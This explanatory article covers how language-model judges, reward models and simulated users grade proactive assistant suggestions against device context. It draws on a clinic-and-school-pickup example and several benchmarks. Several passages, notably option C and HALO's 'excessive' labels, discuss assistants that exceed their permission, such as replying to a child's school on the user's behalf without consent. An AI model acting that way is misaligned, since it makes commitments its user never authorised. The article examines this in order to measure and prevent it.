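# Language-model judges for grading proactive suggestions against device context

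## Proactive suggestions, device context and the model that judges them

A proactive suggestion is any offer, reminder or action that an assistant initiates without a request. A proactive assistant is software that follows what happens on a phone, computer or wearable device and makes such suggestions. Most assistants built on language models, such as ChatGPT, are reactive, meaning they wait for a typed or spoken request. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with an email proposing a meeting. A reactive assistant adds the meeting to the calendar once the user asks, whereas a proactive one picks up the email and offers to add it. In an example from *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a roommate texts that the soap has run out, and the assistant adds soap to the user's half-finished shopping list.

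Proactive assistance predates language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out principles for combining automated services with the user's direct control, using LookOut, a system for scheduling and managing meetings, as its example. According to *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), many early assistants followed predefined rules, such as giving a reminder or a health alert when a condition was met. A tester could check such an assistant against its own rules. A language model can make suggestions in nearly any situation, including those its developers never listed, where testers have no rules to check it against. *Proactive Computing* (2026) defines the field as systems that infer the user's context, anticipate needs and act before the user explicitly asks, which covers both generations.

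### What the device records

Device context is what the device records about the moment: time, location, calendar, messages, notifications, settings, open apps and recent activity. *ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark for phone assistants, sorts this context into the user's profile, the device's status, information about the outside world, and the user's recent actions. In one example that uses all four, the user usually sets the air conditioner to 23 °C, the navigation app shows that the user is nearly home, the temperature outside is above 35 °C, and the user has just complained about the heat on a social platform. Together these facts support an offer to switch on the air conditioner, though each alone would be weak grounds for interrupting the user.

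Wearables add more context. The glasses-and-phone system of Yang and colleagues takes in video from the wearer's viewpoint, sound, motion and location, and can show the next bus time as the wearer walks up to a stop. Most of what a device records is irrelevant to what the user needs at that moment. Kong and colleagues imitate this by padding their test cases with 5 to 20 times as much irrelevant text as relevant text.

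### An example: the clinic and the school

It is 14:20. The user is in a clinic, in an appointment that the calendar shows until 15:00, and has switched on Do Not Disturb, the setting that silences notifications. At 14:18 the child's school sent a message: the user must collect the child by 15:00. The drive takes 25 minutes. To arrive in time the user has to leave by 14:35, well before the appointment ends. Consider five things the assistant might do:

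- (A) show a one-line alert now;
- (B) show the same alert at 15:00;
- (C) send the school a reply without asking the user;
- (D) show a list of nearby cafés;
- (E) stay silent.

The appointment and the Do Not Disturb setting are both reasons to stay silent, but the message outweighs them, so A is the natural choice. B has the same wording as A but is nearly worthless, because a user who leaves at 15:00 reaches the school at 15:25. Without the time, a reader could not tell the two apart. C responds to the right need but goes further than the user has allowed, since the school may now rely on a promise the user never made. Intervention depth is how far an assistant goes, whether it prepares something, suggests it or carries it out. D is unrelated to the message. E follows the setting exactly and leaves the user to discover the message too late.

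This decision already arises in commercial products. Apple says the Reduce Interruptions mode on its iPads shows only notifications that might need immediate attention, such as "a text about an early pickup from daycare".

### Why testers simulate the context

A real afternoon like this one happens only once, so nobody can observe what the other four outputs would have led to. A recording of it would also contain the school's message, the medical appointment and the child's whereabouts, which few people would share with a research team. Many tests therefore use a simulated device state, which is context written or generated for the test.

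Simulation lets the tester present the same moment repeatedly. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) resets its simulated apps to a starting state, replays the events up to a chosen moment, and then prompts the assistant for its output. It runs ten models through the same set of scenarios this way. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly starts each task on an emulated Android phone from a saved snapshot, and sets the clock to suit the task when the hour matters. Simulated time can also run faster than real time. In the environment of Nathani and colleagues, a coworker's reply can arrive on schedule hours later in simulated time while the whole run takes minutes.

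Language models write much of this device context. For the voice-assistant benchmark in *From Reactive to Proactive* (2026), a model receives a conversation topic and writes app contents around it, including details such as appointment times, dietary restrictions or medical conditions as cues. Lu and colleagues base their data more closely on real activity. They first recorded people's keyboard, mouse and browser use, then used those recordings as patterns for generated events.

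Generated context can look plausible and still fail as a test. Pei and colleagues had a model write 400 scenarios, which an automatic validator and a second model then reviewed. Human auditors still sent 111 of the 400 back for revision. Even when the scenarios are sound, the researchers acknowledge that the designers chose how often each kind of need occurs. An assistant that interrupts wrongly in a fifth of the simulated moments may therefore do so more or less often on an ordinary day.

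### Why a model gives the verdicts

An answer key is of limited help in grading the assistant's output, because the same suggestion can be worded in different ways. Alert A could read "School: collect by 15:00, leave by 14:35" or "You need to set off in 15 minutes to fetch your child", and a program that compares strings would treat these as different answers. More than one kind of help may also be right, so Kong and colleagues allow one to three correct answers for each moment. They also require the assistant to express its proposal as commands the phone can execute, which removes much of the vagueness of ordinary sentences. They still found exact matching too brittle, so they have a language model decide whether the assistant's commands are equivalent to one of the reference answers.

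People could make these decisions, but hiring them is expensive. Kong and colleagues report that human checking and correction of their data took four months and $210,000, with three annotators on every item. This covered the test cases and their reference answers, but not the grading of any future assistant's output. In the study by Pei and colleagues, 20 annotators assessed a sample of 8,000 outputs. Running ten models at all 2,160 moments would have produced 21,600, and each new version of an assistant produces a new set. A language model used as a judge reads the context and the assistant's output and returns a verdict or score. It can grade such a set without anyone recruiting annotators, but its errors then affect the scores it gives.

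### Four cases, two of them silent

The user may or may not need help, and the assistant may or may not offer it, so there are four possible cases. The scheme below follows ProactiveBench, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues.

| | The assistant offers help | The assistant offers nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The user needs help | correct detection, if the user accepts the offer | missed need |
| The user does not need help | false detection | warranted silence |

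Let N be 1 if the user needs help and 0 if not, and let P be the assistant's output, with P = ∅ for silence. The output counts as right, R = 1, if P ≠ ∅ and the user accepts P, or if P = ∅ and N = 0. Otherwise, R = 0.

At 14:20 in the clinic, N is 1, so E is a missed need. If one figure in the school's message were changed so that the child could stay until 16:00, N would be 0, because the user could finish the appointment, leave at 15:00 and arrive with time to spare. E would then be the right choice, and A would interrupt a medical consultation for something that could wait.

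The table misses some distinctions in the example. The café list (D) is offered when the user needs help but does nothing for that need. It would still count as a success if success didn't also require the user to accept the offer, and so would the unauthorised reply (C). B is silence at 14:20 and an offer at 15:00, so it changes columns with time. In a test that covers only the later moment, the assistant will appear to have responded to the school's message.

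An evaluation that scores only the offers leaves out the right-hand column, where the assistant stays silent, which distorts results in both directions. An assistant that speaks up once a month, only when it is certain, can have a perfect acceptance rate while missing nearly every need. Of the ten models Pei and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8-27B took the opposite approach and held back in only 0.38% of its responses. Its rate of wrongful inaction was accordingly 0%, but human annotators found just 55.13% of its responses acceptable. Gemini 3.8 Flash held back in 30.13% of its responses. The annotators counted 7.38% of its responses as wrongful inaction, but it still had the highest acceptability of the ten, at 72.88%.

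At 623 moments that the two models shared, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, by 28.89 percentage points. Compared with Flash, it gained 5.94 points from accepted interventions but lost 20.71 points from accepted silence, which left its overall acceptability 14.77 points lower. Counting only accepted interventions would have wrongly ranked Pro above Flash. In a similar comparison of two Qwen models, however, the one that intervened more often had the higher acceptability, by 14.43 points.

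Scoring an assistant only on staying silent would be no better, because one that never acted would get a perfect score. Kong and colleagues report a false trigger rate, the share of moments calling for no action at which the assistant acts anyway. When they trained a model to write out its reasoning first, this rate fell from 14.77% to 2.21%, but the share of fully correct outputs also fell, from 19.15% to 7.38%. Chen and colleagues therefore report separately how often an assistant acts when it should, stays silent when it should, and stops after the user has refused. One large Qwen model scored 73.7% on staying silent and 75.0% on stopping, but 31.8% on acting.

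### Four kinds of evaluator

Benchmarks get their verdicts from four kinds of evaluator, often in combination.

A rule-based check is an ordinary program that tests facts about the output or the device's state afterwards. In the clinic, it could verify that the alert appeared before 14:35 and that no message went to the school without consent, but not whether the alert's wording was useful.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the context, the assistant's output and written grading instructions. Nobody has trained it for the task, so changing its standards means rewriting the instructions.

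A reward model is a judge trained on human verdicts. Lu and colleagues trained a small open model on 1,640 examples. Three annotators decided whether they would accept the task proposed in each example.

A user simulator is a language model that plays the user during a test and accepts or rejects suggestions. Its answer changes what happens next. In the environment of Nathani and colleagues, the assistant carries out a plan only after the simulated user accepts it, and the simulated user may also ignore an offer and open the email first. The researchers caution that a simulated user may not reproduce fatigue, mood or multitasking.

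Chen and colleagues combine three of the four. Rules check the phone's state, a prompted judge scores qualities such as fit with the user's preferences, and a simulated user answers the assistant's questions.

### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human raters' verdicts, which serve as the standard. Suppose the raters accept 60 of 100 outputs, and the judge approves 70, including 55 that the raters also accept.

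Precision is the fraction of the judge's approvals that the raters agree with, here 55 of 70, or 79%. The other 15 are false approvals, which the raters rejected. Recall is the fraction of the outputs approved by the raters that the judge also approves, here 55 of 60, or 92%. Many papers combine the two into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 85% here.

The judge and the raters give the same verdict on 80 outputs, the 55 that both accept and 25 that both reject. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. Two parties who handed out approvals at random, one at a rate of 70% and the other at 60%, would agree on 54% of outputs (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Cohen's kappa subtracts this expected agreement and divides by the most that anyone could gain over it:

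kappa = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Correcting for chance matters because a lenient judge can score well without it. A judge that approved all 100 outputs would have a recall of 100%, an F1 score of 75% and a raw agreement of 60%, but a kappa of 0.

Researchers use the terms precision and recall for assistants as well as judges. An assistant's precision is the share of its offers that the user accepts, and its recall is normally the share of real needs that it meets. Lu and colleagues describe assistant recall as also including moments of warranted silence, so their recall and F1 figures for assistants are not directly comparable with figures from studies that use the usual definition.

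## What the judge is shown, what it is asked and what it returns

In each grading call, the tester's program sends the judge one prompt containing the device context, the assistant's output and the grading instructions, then extracts a verdict from the reply. Some testers add a reference answer, which records what help a person wanted at that moment. Changing any of these parts can change the verdict on the same suggestion.

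### The context in the prompt

Testers can describe the moment with a raw log, a summary or a screenshot, but each can obscure important facts. In a raw log of the clinic example, the school's message is one line among a day of notifications, location readings and opened apps. A summary is easier to read, but its writer chooses which facts to include. "The school has sent a message" omits the deadline, which a judge needs to tell that an alert at 14:20 is useful and one at 15:00 is not. A screenshot contains only what was on the display, and Do Not Disturb may have kept the message from appearing there.

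The tester also has to pair each output with the device state from the time it appeared. If the program pairs alert B, which appears at 15:00, with the device state saved at 14:20, the alert seems to leave 15 minutes to spare, and the judge has no basis for scoring it lower than A.

Published designs differ considerably in what they show the judge. For ProAgent, the glasses-and-phone system, Yang and colleagues give the judge, GPT-5.2, the number and time of a video frame, the visual and sensor context at that point, and the assistant's message, but not what the user did next.

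In KnowU-Bench, the judge works from evidence that a program extracts after the task. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a student wants the assistant to ask his mother for money. The judge receives the recipient, the wording of the text message, and the student's preferences for tone and emoji, but not the screens the assistant went through. The preferences come from a profile hidden from the assistant, so the judge can mark the assistant down for missing a preference it could only infer from activity logs.

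*LlamaPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind KnowU-Bench) presents an assistant that listens to a conversation and whispers one to three words into the wearer's ear. The judge, GPT-4o, is given a transcript of the whole conversation, including what the wearer said after each whisper. In one generated dialogue, the wearer mentions a neighbour and pauses, the assistant whispers "Liu Lin", and the wearer then uses the name. The assistant found the name in a short text about the wearer's life. The judge's prompts include only the dialogue, so it can check whether the wearer used the name but not whether the name was correct.

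The judge's prompt also defines each silence marker as one second, although the marker stands for half a second in the generated dialogues. This definition makes the pauses twice as long as intended, and the judge has to comment on the timeliness of every whisper.

In the *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE), the simulated user judges the assistant's proposals. It receives the current screen as text, its own past actions, and notifications shortened as they would be on a real phone. The assistant receives every notification in full, so it can base a proposal on an email even if the user has seen only its first lines.

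### What the judge compares the suggestion with

Without a standard, the judge can grade a suggestion only by its own prediction of what a user would like. Yang and colleagues take their standard from the users. Twenty participants reviewed their own recordings, 92 hours in total, marked the start and end of each period in which they would have accepted help, and described the help they wanted. These windows of need lasted 2.8 minutes on average.

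The judge first checks whether the message falls inside a window. If it falls outside, the judge must treat any substantive message as a false interruption and generally give it a low score. If it falls inside, the judge compares it with the help the participant described and with the scene, then considers whether it is relevant, timely, specific enough to act on, and unobtrusive enough to justify the interruption. The judge returns a single score from 1 to 5.

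If the user in the clinic had marked a window from 14:18 to 14:35, alert A would score high because it falls inside the window and matches the need. B would score low because it falls outside, although it concerns the right thing. The café list, D, is irrelevant. The unauthorised reply to the school, C, could score well because it is relevant, prompt and specific, it doesn't interrupt anyone, and none of the four criteria covers permission. This gap matters less for ProAgent, whose typical tools look up bus times, prices and the weather, than it would for an assistant that can send messages.

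Because the judge checks the window first, its scores also depend on how thoroughly people marked their recordings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that participants left some acceptable moments unmarked. For example, a participant might not mark a moment for a reminder to stand up after sitting for a long time, but find the reminder reasonable when they see it. Under its instructions, the judge gives such a reminder a low score, however good it is. Partly for this reason, the researchers also had the same 20 people rate the assistance directly.

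Yang and colleagues also count timing twice. They report false and missed detections as separate rates, then grade usefulness with a judge that checks timing first. They attribute ProAgent's lead in usefulness partly to its more accurate timing. The usefulness score therefore does not measure the quality of the messages independently of their timing.

LlamaPIE has no marked windows. Chen and colleagues instead give GPT-4o nine principles of proactive behaviour, which they take from earlier work by Myers and Yorke-Smith. Assistance should be valuable, pertinent, competent, unobtrusive, transparent, controllable, deferent, anticipatory and safe. The researchers use these principles in two separate prompts. One asks for a score from 1 to 5 on each principle for every whisper. The other includes the principles as background, but bases the grade on what the wearer did with the whisper:

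1. It was irrelevant, and the wearer ignored it.
2. It was relevant but redundant.
3. It was relevant, but the wearer did not act on it.
4. The wearer used it later.
5. The wearer used it immediately.

The two prompts can produce scores that move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues ran LlamaPIE on generated dialogues and on recordings of real mock job interviews. The average grade for use was 4.21 on one generated test set and 3.68 on the interviews, while the scores on eight of the nine principles were higher on the interviews. The students never heard the whispers, because LlamaPIE processed the recordings afterwards. When the judge marks a whisper as "used" in an interview, the student just happened to say something similar. The scores on the principles don't depend on such coincidences, but they reflect only the judge's assessment of the whisper.

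Grading by use would also penalise a good early warning. If alert A appears at 14:20 and the user gets up at 14:33, the alert was "used later" and gets a 4, even though it was meant to give advance notice.

Twenty-one annotators graded whispers from 120 generated dialogues on the five-point scale of use. The judge's grades correlated with a randomly chosen human grade at 0.65, compared with 0.64 between two humans. Chen and colleagues did not have humans check the scores on the nine principles because they considered it too time-consuming.

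In PARE, the simulated user judges the assistant's proposals against the task it has been given, such as scheduling a meeting with Alice after an email about it. It checks whether a proposal fits this task and the user's recent actions, whether the available apps can carry it out, and whether it would help or interrupt. Nathani and colleagues instruct the simulated user to be "EXTREMELY STRICT", to reject vague proposals, and to reject whenever it isn't sure. This makes false approvals less likely but also leads it to reject some good proposals. In particular, it is unlikely to accept an offer outside the assigned task, even one that a real person would welcome.

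The simulated user's strictness also depends on which model plays it. In a test on 50 scenarios, GPT-5-mini accepted 70.7% of the proposals from an assistant running on GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet accepted 34.7%, and the small model Qwen 3 4B accepted 77.0%. The figures only partly support Nathani and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking of the assistants stays the same whichever model plays the user. The assistant running on Claude had the highest acceptance rate with all three simulated users. With GPT-5-mini as the user, it also completed more tasks than the one running on Gemini 3 Flash (45.5% against 35.0%), but with Qwen as the user it completed fewer (36.5% against 44.5%).

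### Reasoning before the verdict

All four designs have the judge give its reasoning before its score so that the reasoning can influence the score. A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, with each word depending on those before it, so an explanation that came after the score could only justify a decision already made. Yang and colleagues also require the reasoning to begin by stating whether the moment lies inside a window.

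LlamaPIE's prompt has the judge score a whisper on nine principles, with an explanation for each, before it assesses whether saying nothing would have been better. The judge therefore writes nine explanations even when the whisper should not have been given. Putting the question first would make the judge assess whether the moment called for help before it assessed the wording.

### Combining rules with a model

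For KnowU-Bench, Chen and colleagues combine the results of rule-based checks with the judge's score in one formula:

S = λ·S_rule + (1 − λ)·S_llm

S_rule is the program's score, S_llm is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and each task has its own weight λ between 0 and 1. The combined score depends only on the rules when λ = 1 and only on the judge when λ = 0.

Take the student who needs money from his mother. The rules confirm that the message reached her, so S_rule = 1. The grading instructions call for casual language, slang and playful emoji. Suppose the assistant wrote a polite, slightly stiff message, which the judge scores at 0.5 for partial alignment. If λ is 0.4, a value chosen here for illustration, then

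S = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70

KnowU-Bench counts a task as a success only if S is above 0.99, so this task fails. With S_rule = 1, success requires S_llm > 1 − 0.01/(1 − λ), which is about 0.983 for λ = 0.4. A judge that avoided full marks and gave excellent work 0.95 would fail every such task. If S_rule = 0, S cannot exceed 0.6, and the task fails whatever the judge returns.

The average of S keeps the partial credit that the threshold discards, so it can rank assistants differently from the success rate. On the harder personalised tasks, where a vague request depends on the user's preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.75 and Seed 2.0 Pro averaged 0.57, yet Seed succeeded on 27.9% of the tasks and Gemini on only 20.9%. Gemini's average was higher because it more often came close without getting everything right.

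Chen and colleagues describe blending rules with the model judge only for personalised tasks. They write that λ is proportional to the share of a task's requirements that depend on preferences, so that the judge gets more weight when that share is larger. Taken literally, the formula would do the reverse, because a larger λ gives more weight to the rules. To achieve the stated aim, λ would have to fall as that share rises.

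The paper says in general terms that the evaluation of proactive tasks is hybrid, but it gives no weights. It reports success rates for these tasks but not the average score, which would show partial credit from a judge. A program can check the outcomes it names, such as acting after a refusal, so the judge probably plays little part. A language model still affects the result, because GPT-4o plays the user and decides whether to consent when the assistant asks.

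To test the evaluator, the researchers had four human experts score 26 trajectories, each a complete record of an assistant's attempt at a task. They then compared the experts' mean score for each trajectory with two automatic scores, one from the rules alone and one from the hybrid. The hybrid had the lower mean absolute error, so its scores were closer to the experts' on average.

Part of this advantage may come from the scale. If the experts' mean is 0.7, a rule that returns only 0 or 1 is off by at least 0.3, while a hybrid score can be exactly 0.7. The comparison also lacks a model judging without rules, so it doesn't show whether adding the rules helped.

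The check is weak evidence about how the hybrid performs on proactive tasks. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the 26 trajectories were proactive, or the error on those alone. If most were personalised, the result shows that a judge helps decide whether a message to one's mother has the right tone. The hybrid could do that well and still add nothing to deciding whether a user in a clinic wants an alert at all.

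### One prompt, three verdict formats

A judge prompt for the clinic example might read as follows:

> An assistant on a phone has acted without a request from the user. Grade its output.
>
> Context: The time is [time of output]. The user is at a clinic, in an appointment that ends at 15:00. Do Not Disturb is on. At 14:18 the child's school wrote that the user must collect the child by 15:00. The drive takes 25 minutes. The user has not allowed the assistant to send messages.
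>
> Output: [text or action, or "none"]
>
> First decide whether the user needs help now and, if so, by when. Then compare the output with that need. Write two or three sentences of reasoning, and end with the verdict.

The sentence about permission is necessary. Without it, the judge would have to guess whether the reply to the school was welcome.

The prompt still needs a verdict format. A binary format asks whether the user would accept or reject the output, and accepts "none" only if the user needs no help. A five-point format needs a description for each grade:

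- 5: meets the need in time and within what the user has allowed;
- 4: does the same with a small flaw, such as clumsy wording;
- 3: responds to the need but leaves the user something to put right;
- 2: responds to the need too late to help;
- 1: does nothing for the need.

A third format asks separately whether the output responds to the need, whether it comes in time, and whether it stays within what the user has allowed. The human labels in HALO, the benchmark by Pei and colleagues, also treat timing and scope separately. Applying the instructions by hand gives these verdicts:

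| Output | Binary | Five-point | Responds to need | In time | Within permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alert at 14:20 | accept | 5 | yes | yes | yes |
| B: alert at 15:00 | reject | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| C: reply to the school | reject | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| D: list of cafés | reject | 1 | no | not applicable | yes |
| E: silence | reject | 1 | no | not applicable | yes |

The binary verdict is the easiest to compare with a person's decision to accept or dismiss a suggestion, and it can be used directly to compute precision, recall and kappa. It doesn't record why a suggestion was rejected, so B, C, D and E all receive the same failing verdict, although a developer would fix B by changing when the alert appears and C by restricting what the assistant may send.

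An accept-or-reject verdict also forces cases into two categories that may not fit. When Nathani and colleagues analysed their simulated user's responses, they added a third category, in which the user looks for more information before deciding, for instance by opening the email behind a proposal. Of the seven assistants, the small model Gemma 3 4B had the lowest share of proposals accepted directly (16.0%) and also the lowest share rejected (6.4%). In 74.7% of cases the simulated user looked for information first, which the researchers take as a sign that the proposal came too early. Reporting only the acceptance rate would suggest that Gemma made bad proposals, although most of them never received a clear verdict.

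Even this third category partly reflects the test's setup. Across the seven assistants, between 62% and 80% of the proposals that sent the user looking for information were still unresolved when the simulation reached its ten-turn limit. The user might have accepted some of them in a longer run.

A five-point scale records how bad a failure was, but whoever wrote the grades chose their order. The scale above puts C two points ahead of D because C at least concerns the child. A user who discovers that the phone has made a promise to the school might well prefer D, the café list. Averaging the grades also hides how bad individual failures were. An assistant that produces A half the time and C the other half averages 4, the same as one that always sends a correct alert with clumsy wording. Reporting a success rate also requires a cut-off, and C passes if the cut-off is 3 but fails if it is 4.

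With separate questions, the tester can see that B fails because it is late and C fails because it exceeds its permission, and can count which problem is more common over many moments. But separate answers don't give an overall result. If an output must pass every question, the result is the same as the binary verdict. If the tester averages the answers, B and C each score two-thirds, so the average, like the binary verdict, doesn't distinguish them.

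The answers also don't capture problems that none of the questions cover. D and E have identical answers in the table, but D interrupts a medical appointment with a list of cafés and E interrupts nothing. Adding a question about needless interruption would distinguish them. Yang and colleagues include a similar criterion, unobtrusiveness.

### How each design grades silence

If the school's deadline moves to 16:00, the right choice at 14:20 is to suggest nothing. The binary format allows for this because it accepts "none" when the user needs no help. The five-point scale above has no grade for silence because every description on it refers to a need. The published designs handle silence in the following ways.

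| Design | Silence when the user needs help | Silence when the user needs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | no grade described; counts as a missed detection | eligible for the top score |
| LlamaPIE, grade for each whisper | no grade | no grade |
| LlamaPIE, scores for the whole dialogue | can lower the score for value | raises the score for rare intervention |
| PARE | no verdict; can lower the task success rate | no verdict |
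| KnowU-Bench | lowers the rate of acting when needed | raises the rate of staying silent when appropriate |

In LlamaPIE, Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the assistant that differed in how many examples of silence they had been trained on. Over 1,324 turns of the recorded interviews, the versions whispered 180, 101 and 28 times, with average grades of 3.59, 3.68 and 3.43. The researchers chose the version with the highest average. Because that average covers only the whispers each version produced, it can't show whether the chosen version missed needs that the one with 180 whispers had met.

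In their other prompt, silence does affect the two scores the judge gives the whole dialogue. A dialogue with no whispers should generally get a high score for the rarity of interventions. For the value score, the judge must consider whether the assistant missed a moment when the wearer really needed help. An assistant that never speaks should therefore score high on rarity but low on value if the wearer needed help, a difference that averaging the two scores would hide.

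In PARE's formal model, an accepted proposal scores +1, a rejected one −1, and anything else 0. Waiting scores 0, the same as a proposal that the user sets aside to look for information. A failure to help can show up only in whether the user's task gets done, and that measure is indirect because the simulated user may complete the task alone.

KnowU-Bench uses a written user profile to determine when silence is right. It runs each proactive situation with four different users, whose habits may call for different behaviour. One profile describes a researcher who switches off his 07:30 alarm on Friday nights. Doing this for him would count as a success, but doing it for someone who works on Saturdays would be a serious failure. A program can check the alarm, so grading doesn't require a judgement about what people in general would like.

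ProAgent's scale gives silence outside a window of need the same top score as excellent help inside one. This avoids favouring an assistant that talks too much, but it makes the average score depend on which moments the tester includes. Suppose a tester grades 100 moments, five of them inside a window of need, and silence in those five scores 1. An assistant that never speaks scores 5 on each of the other 95 and averages 4.8. If 50 of the moments were inside a window, it would average 3.0.

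## Which human verdict the judge is meant to reproduce

Testers have to decide whose verdict a judge should reproduce before they can check the judge against it. In the clinic, the user could say at 14:20 whether alert A was welcome. Someone who wasn't there could read the log later and decide whether the alert was good. A researcher could also describe a parent's habits and preferences and work out how that parent would react. Any of these verdicts could define "helpful", but they can differ. A user who is hearing a worrying diagnosis might resent even this alert, while a reader of the log sees only an appointment and a deadline.

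The user's own reaction is the verdict closest to the assistant's purpose, because the user knows things the log omits, such as whether the other parent has already left for the school. But asking for it interrupts the user a second time, and the user answers before the consequences are clear. Someone who swipes the alert away at 14:20 may be grateful for it ten minutes later. The user's reaction also covers only the one suggestion that appeared. An outside rater can judge all five outputs from the same log, but has to guess what the user would have thought. A written persona removes some of the guessing by stating the user's preferences, but those preferences are made up.

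### HALO's outside raters

Pei and colleagues used outside raters for HALO. The people in its scenarios are fictional, so there is no real user to ask. The 20 annotators judged 800 outputs from each of the ten models. For each output, the annotator saw the events so far, the records the assistant had looked up, the action it took and the result of that action in the simulated apps.

The annotator first confirms or corrects the intervention depth, which the software fills in from the command the assistant used. Level 0 means the assistant only observed, level 1 that it drew the user's attention to something, level 2 that it prepared something, and level 3 that it carried something out. The annotator then accepts or rejects the output. To be accepted, the output must offer useful help, be grounded in the evidence, and have suitable timing and scope. The annotator can also accept silence when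 restraint is warranted.

Accepted outputs are automatically labelled "appropriate" for both timing and intensity. For a rejected intervention, the annotator labels the timing as premature, belated or appropriate, and the intensity as insufficient, excessive or appropriate. "Excessive" means going beyond what the evidence or the user's permission supports. Rejected silence gets only the label "inaction". Annotators can also flag other problems, such as an irrelevant action or a claim without evidence.

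Applying these labels by hand to the clinic example gives the following:

| Output | Level | Verdict | Timing | Intensity | Other issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: alert at 14:20 | 1 | accept | appropriate | appropriate | none |
| B: alert at 15:00 | 1 | reject | belated | appropriate | none |
| C: reply to the school | 3 | reject | appropriate | excessive | none |
| D: list of cafés | 1 | reject | appropriate | insufficient | irrelevant action |
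| E: silence | 0 | reject | inaction | inaction | none |

The labels for D are the least certain, because a list of cafés would not be useful at any time in this situation, and adding more cafés to it would not help. With the later deadline of 16:00, A would get the label "premature".

The annotators rejected 3,575 of the 8,000 outputs. Of these, 2,188 (61.20%) were premature, excessive or both. Premature help was almost three times as common as belated help, and excessive help was about twice as common as insufficient help. Pei and colleagues call such over-proactivity the dominant failure, although its share across the ten models ranged from 44.23% to 79.66% and exceeded half for only six.

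The share of premature labels also depends on how the researchers built the test. They required every scenario to include at least one moment when help would come too early and at least one when it would come too late, then sampled moments evenly across each sequence of events. A test with fewer early moments would have produced fewer premature labels from the same assistants.

Among the 991 rejected interventions whose timing was appropriate, the most common fault varied with the depth of the intervention. Of the 623 that only drew the user's attention to something, 52.81% were insufficient, while 76.28% of the 312 that carried out an action were excessive. In one household scenario, an accepted alert passed on an instruction not to pry the panel and gave a concrete way to arrange a service call. Another model's alert suggested freeing the panel and gave no usable contact, and the annotator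 rejected it as insufficient.

Extra detail had the opposite effect in a family scenario, where a stored authorisation allowed a message with only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent those two words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 added a name, a location and a request for Saturday morning, and the annotator rejected its message as excessive. Both models had looked up the restriction. A judge that didn't have the authorisation in its prompt would probably prefer Opus's message, because it is easier to understand.

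### What one verdict per output leaves out

In HALO, a single annotator judged all the outputs in a scenario, so a strict annotator was equally strict with all ten models. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but not comparisons between scenarios. If Pei and colleagues divided the work evenly, each annotator covered 20 scenarios, equal to half of the 40 in each of the test's ten areas of life. Annotators found 58.88% of outputs acceptable in household scenarios and 50.88% in social ones. Some of that gap may come from which annotators judged which scenarios.

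A single annotator's verdict doesn't show whether a case is clear or borderline. Suppose 95 of 100 users would welcome one alert and 55 of 100 would welcome another. One annotator will probably accept both, and the two alerts will then have the same label in the data.

It also leaves unclear how well a perfect judge could score. If each annotator departs from the majority view on 15% of outputs, a judge that always gave the majority view would match only 85% of their labels, and the other 15% would look like the judge's mistakes.

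Pei and colleagues report two people's verdicts on the same item only for HALO's scenario audit. Two reviewers decided whether each scenario was fit for use, and they agreed on whether to approve it in 235 of 400 cases (59%). They approved 74% of the time overall, and two people approving at random at that rate would agree about 62% of the time, so their agreement was no better than chance. The annotators who judged the assistant's output may have been more consistent, since their task was different and they had a shared briefing and a practice run, but nobody can check this without second verdicts on the same outputs.

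*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for proactive behaviour in conversations, had 17 raters grade 60 items as pass, partial or fail in its human check. They gave 258 ratings, with several for most items. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows any number of raters, was 0.69. The raters shared much of their standard but still disagreed on a fair number of items. The researchers had excluded one further rater for agreeing too little with the model judge. Such a rule can remove careless raters, but also those who want different things from an assistant.

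### Model judges tested on HALO's labels

Pei and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-4B, as judges. They compared each model's verdicts with the human labels on 400 outputs, before and after training it on the other 7,600.

| Judge | Accept or reject, before | Accept or reject, after | All three labels, before | All three labels, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.50% | 56.00% | 33.75% | 22.75% |
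| Qwen3.5-4B | 51.25% | 54.75% | 44.75% | 16.00% |

Training improved the verdicts but made the judges less likely to get the verdict, timing and intensity all correct. Even the improved verdicts are poor. The annotators accepted 55.3% of all 8,000 outputs, so if the 400 have a similar mix, a program that accepted everything would do about as well as the trained judges. If it also labelled all timing and intensity as appropriate, it would get all three labels right about 55% of the time, more often than either model did before or after training.

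The test also favoured the trained judges, because the 400 outputs came from the same scenarios as the training data and the researchers used them to choose which version of each trained model to keep. Pei and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. It covers no large model, so a stronger judge might do much better. It is also unclear how much of the error comes from the judges and how much from labels a second annotator would have disagreed with.

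### How far observers and users agree

HALO has no real users, so it can't show how far its annotators' verdicts differ from those of the person the assistant interrupts. *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues, 2005) gives some idea of the difference in an office setting. The researchers recorded 602 hours in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer prompted each administrator to rate how interruptible they currently were, from 1 to 5. Forty other people then watched the recordings and estimated those ratings.

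The observers distinguished "highly non-interruptible" moments from all others with 76.9% accuracy. Always guessing that a moment was not in this category would have been 68% accurate, so the observers reduced errors by only a little over a quarter. A statistical model reached 82.4% using simple facts about the room that people had coded from the recordings.

These ratings concern the moment, not a particular suggestion, and a user in a "non-interruptible" moment might still want the school's message. But they show that a person watching video with sound often misjudges how another person feels about an interruption, and a rater reading a device log has less information.

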